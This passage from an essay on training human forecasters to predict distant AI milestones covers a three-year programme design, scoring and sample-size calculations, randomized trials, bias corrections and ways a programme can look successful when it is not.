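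A training programme can test for drift more directly by asking trainees to predict their own future forecasts. A trainee who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance of happening by 2050 would also estimate the probability they will give it a year from now, averaged over everything that might happen in between. If they answer 40%, they should either raise today's forecast or explain why they haven't.

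## Designing a programme and testing whether it worked

An organiser could combine these methods in a three-year programme. Suppose the target question is whether a named country will be training its own leading AI models in 2050. This question passed the earlier checks for whether a question is worth training on. Trainees must forecast any two-year questions by the end of the first year if the organiser wants the answers before the programme ends. Most of the teaching therefore has to come early, which fits the evidence that people gain most from their first round of calibration feedback.

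| Quarter | Main work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settle the wording of the target question. Everyone forecasts it, gives reasons and takes a first test. Then assign people at random to training or a control group. |
| 2 | Practise on quick questions, with calibration feedback. Learn to find base rates. Start a ladder on the computing power of the country's largest AI model. |
| 3 | Study the country's AI industry. Write proxy questions, such as whether it will open a data centre above a certain size within two years. |
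| 4 | Make conditional forecasts on the proxies and start a second ladder. Take the main test, with no feedback. |
| 5–10 | Hindcast over 5 and 10 years how costly technologies, such as satellite launchers, spread between countries. Start a ladder every six months. Each quarter, forecast the target again and predict another skilled group's answer. |
| 11 | Take a second test, made up of 25-year hindcasts and new six-month questions. |
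| 12 | Score both tests and give a final forecast of the target. |

The closest existing project is LEAP, the monthly panel on AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. One of its question ladders covers the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who have at most a year's experience, with forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2040. In 2026 the institute repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. LEAP records opinions and doesn't train anyone, but a programme could borrow its questions and compare trainees with its panel. The institute revised LEAP's launch report after a critic found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's views. A programme should therefore use separate questions for trainees' own forecasts and their predictions of another group's forecasts.

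Each score can correct some errors and not others.

| Score | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and discrimination on quick questions | General over- or underconfidence | Errors peculiar to AI or to long horizons |
| Accuracy at each step of a ladder | Ranges that widen too slowly, or a wrong growth rate | A change of pace after the last scored step |
| Actual against promised movement when a condition resolves | Exaggerated conditional forecasts | A mistaken link between the early event and the target |
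| Hindcasts | Neglect of base rates over long periods | A false belief that AI will resemble the past |
| Distance from another group's median | Ignorance of what others know | Mistakes that both groups share |
| Consistency and drift of the target forecast | Contradictions and predictable revisions | Numbers that fit together but are wrong |

Trainers can also score the written reasons people give for their forecasts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for sixty patterns of reasoning. A score combining these patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones, so a trainer could use it to decide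 who needs help. All the explanations concerned questions that resolved within weeks or months.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose events that trainees give a 10% chance really happen 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the trainees are in fact calibrated, the number of independent answers needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]²

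which rounds up to 86. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. All 86 have to be forecasts of about 10%, so if only a tenth of a trainee's forecasts are near 10%, the test needs some 860 questions. Telling a true rate of 2% from a stated 1% takes almost 1,000 answers at that level, which rules out a direct test for most forecasts of disaster. Recruiting more trainees doesn't help here, because 200 people answering the same 86 questions still see only 86 outcomes.

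The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are unrelated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 86 answers are worth 86 ÷ 9.5, or about 9. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no number of such answers is ever worth more than 10. Nine independent answers tell us very little. A forecaster whose 10% should have been 20% would see at most one of nine events happen 44% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see the same 77% of the time.

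### Why AI milestones arrive together

AI milestones share causes. A better chip or training method can raise scores on many tests at once, and a few companies build most of the leading systems. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve tests, from academic questions to paid professional work. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. These correlations are between the scores of different models, so we can't put 0.79 into the formula for forecast outcomes. But they suggest that twelve questions about twelve AI tests give a forecaster far fewer than twelve independent chances to be right or wrong.

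Forecasters' errors can also be correlated. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives. A whole panel could therefore make the same mistake about the pace of progress and repeat it on every question.

Comparing trained and untrained people on the same questions removes only part of this problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster in 2024 answering many questions about American policy in 2025. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win the election has about an even chance of an excellent score on all of them. Similarly, a course that happened to make people expect faster AI progress would look successful in a fast year and harmful in a slow one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing from several starting dates, the same remedy as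 for hindcasts.

A programme also needs questions on unrelated subjects, such as disease, trade, sport and elections. If questions within a subject have a correlation of 0.1 and those from different subjects have none, 120 questions, five from each of 24 subjects, are worth about 86 independent answers. That is enough to show whether trainees have become better calibrated in general, but not whether they understand AI. The AI questions could show that, but they are worth too few independent answers to settle it within three years.

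### A fair trial

Organisers should assign volunteers at random to a training group or a comparison group, since people who choose to be trained may already be better forecasters. Assigning them after the first test lets organisers check that the groups started out alike.

The control group should spend as much time on forecasting as the trained group. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the control group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips, while the trained group took about half an hour of training and was afterwards more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. In this programme, controls could answer the same practice questions and read about the same subjects without lessons or calibration feedback. Organisers should record everyone's hours. In the Good Judgment Project, Chang and colleagues found that controls reported 4.1 hours a week and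 trained forecasters 3.7, so extra time doesn't explain the trained group's lead.

Detecting an effect of 0.56 standard deviations with the same 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 50 people in each group. The Good Judgment Project's effect in its fourth season was about half as large, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 200 people in each group. Samples of these sizes only make it likely that other people would show the same effect on the same questions. To test whether the effect would appear on other questions, the analysis has to treat the questions as a sample too.

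The main test should cover every combination of subject and horizon. By the end of the first year, trainees will have seen answers only to questions with horizons of up to six months, so two years is an untrained horizon.

| | Trained horizon: six months | Untrained horizon: two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained subject** | Will the country's largest AI company release a new model? | Will its largest model use ten times today's computing power? |
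| **Untrained subject** | Will measles cases in Brazil rise? | Will Brazil's vaccination rate pass 95%? |

If trainees did better only in the top left cell, that would mean they had learned to answer questions like the ones they practised on. Better results in the bottom right cell would be the best evidence of transfer that a three-year programme could get from real forecasts. The 25-year hindcasts in quarter 11 test a much longer horizon than the 5 and 10 years trainees will have practised on. People may half-remember some of the answers, but this should help both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's own score.

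It also helps to compare the same person on different kinds of question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) did this for 202 forecasters who had each forecast at least 40 events of each of two kinds, so differences between the people who chose each kind couldn't explain the result. Everyone in the trial should answer every test question, on the same day. Otherwise people can pick the easy ones, and Merkle and Hartman's method for separating calibration from discrimination doesn't directly apply to forecasters who answer different sets of questions.

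For measured quantities, organisers should record a trend rule before the test, such as "growth continues at its average rate over the past three years". If trained people beat controls but not the rule, they may have learned something, but the rule forecasts at least as well without any training. An AI forecaster is a useful second benchmark, but several systems now match superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, so a trainee who copies their answers will look well trained. The trained and control groups therefore need the same rules on AI help, and a supervised session without it could check whether their scores hold up.

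MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a bonus should rise in proportion to the score, because a prize for coming first rewards gambling by those who are behind. Such a prize can also make the leader too cautious. While leading near the end of a World Cup forecasting contest, MacKay gave safer probabilities than those he had calculated, to protect his lead. He won by 0.002, which he attributes to luck.

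Organisers should be equally slow to name a best trainee. In MacKay's example, where every event has a 50% chance, someone whose forecasts are all ten percentage points off beats a perfect forecaster 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% over 400. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) likewise found that tournaments of 100 questions are too short to show differences in long-term accuracy.

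### Correcting a forecast for a measured bias

If a test shows a steady bias, an organiser can correct later forecasts with a formula. The usual one works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

Changing b shifts every forecast in the same direction. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them towards 50%.

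Suppose events that trainees gave a 10% chance happened 20% of the time. A shift that multiplies all odds by 2.25 (b = 0.81) would explain this, and so would a squeeze with a = 0.63.

| Stated | Corrected by a shift | Corrected by a squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% | 37% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% |

We can't tell which to use from the record at 10%, but we can from the record at 90%. If events forecast at 90% happened 80% of the time, the squeeze is right, and a 30% forecast for 2050 would become 37%. Even then, if we estimated *a* solely from 86 independent answers near 10%, sampling error alone would leave the corrected forecast anywhere from about 31% to 41%.

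A squeeze can be badly wrong for rare events, since it would turn a 1% forecast into 5%. The alternative is to shrink the forecast towards the base rate for the question. If 5% of comparable countries acquired comparable technologies, moving a 30% forecast halfway to that rate on the log-odds scale gives 13%. Both methods correct for overconfidence, but the squeeze would raise the same forecast to 37%. The organiser should use whichever works better on test questions with similarly low base rates.

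These corrections are most defensible when the new questions resemble the old ones. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters of social science experiments overestimated the effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Shrinking the forecasts for similar experiments would probably make them more accurate.

Applying the 37% correction to forecasts for 2050 is much harder to defend. Bias can change direction with the horizon and the subject, as it did between the forecasting websites and the 25-year border forecasts. It can also be specific to a period. Raising every AI forecast because people underestimated progress from 2022 to 2025 assumes that they will keep underestimating it by as much. Many forecasters have since raised their expectations, so the correction would adjust their forecasts a second time for the same error.

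An organiser can partly test the correction on the ladders by estimating a and b from six-month forecasts, applying them unchanged to the one-year and two-year steps, and seeing whether the scores improve. Unless they do, there is no case for using the correction on 2050, and even an improvement would have to be extrapolated from two years to more than twenty. The sensible course is to publish the uncorrected forecast with the corrected one beside it.

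### Signs of false success

Probably the most common way for a programme to look successful when it isn't is by making people less confident in general. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. Between two tests, they saw predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious given the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only yes-or-no verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and a stated 90% typically corresponded to an actual probability of about 65% before and 77% afterwards, ignoring a small shift. But this group didn't improve more than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart. They had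 learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells deserved more certainty. The second test came in the same session, so we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

An organiser can detect a retreat by fitting the log-odds formula separately to each group's forecasts before and after training, then comparing the corrected forecasts. The formula removes any uniform change in confidence, so any remaining gain must come from better discrimination. A simpler check is to compare total Brier scores on the same questions. If calibration improves but the total does not change, discrimination has fallen by an equal amount.

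A forecaster who states only base rates can look perfectly calibrated, as did the one who gave 40% to all ten invented questions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone achieves perfect calibration by giving each of a hundred cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope.

Trainees may improve only in the question format they practised. If they learned to widen their ranges, the test should include yes-or-no questions, and some questions should use unfamiliar wording or reverse which answer counts as "yes".

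Training may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Course evaluations won't reveal this, and well-written explanations of forecasts are not much better evidence. Karvetski and colleagues found that human raters strongly favoured longer explanations, though length had practically no relation to forecast accuracy. An organiser should ask trainees to predict their own test scores, then compare the predictions with the results.

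When weaker forecasters drop out, a group's average score can improve even if nobody has learned anything. Suppose 80 trainees have an average Brier score of 0.18 and 20 have an average of 0.28, so the group's average is 0.20. If the weaker 20 leave, the average falls to 0.18, a 10% improvement that is about as large as the effect of the Good Judgment Project's training. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists recruiting and keeping better forecasters among the causes of that project's success. Such selection is a good way to build a panel, but it doesn't show that training worked. The analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, and organisers should pay dropouts to take the final test. The 30-question minimum that Chang and colleagues used could hide this problem if training changed who stayed active.

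### Reporting a distant probability

Suppose the trained group's final forecast is a 30% chance that the country will be training its own leading models in 2050. If a report gave only that number, the forecast would seem better supported than it is, because the tests covered only part of the reasoning behind it. The report should also give the exact question, the date, the number of forecasters and the spread of their answers, and then separate the parts of the reasoning that were tested from those that were not.

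| Part of the forecast | Invented result | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| General calibration | Slightly overconfident | 120 answers over two years, worth about 86 |
| Growth of the country's computing power | Doubles every year | Scored to two years, no better than the trend rule |
| Chance if AI spreads like earlier costly technologies | 20% | 25-year hindcasts from six starting dates |
| Chance if it doesn't | 50% | Untested |
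| Chance that the earlier technologies are a good guide | Two in three | Untested |

The 30% comes from the last three rows, as two-thirds of 20% plus one-third of 50%. Readers can replace any of those numbers they doubt with their own.
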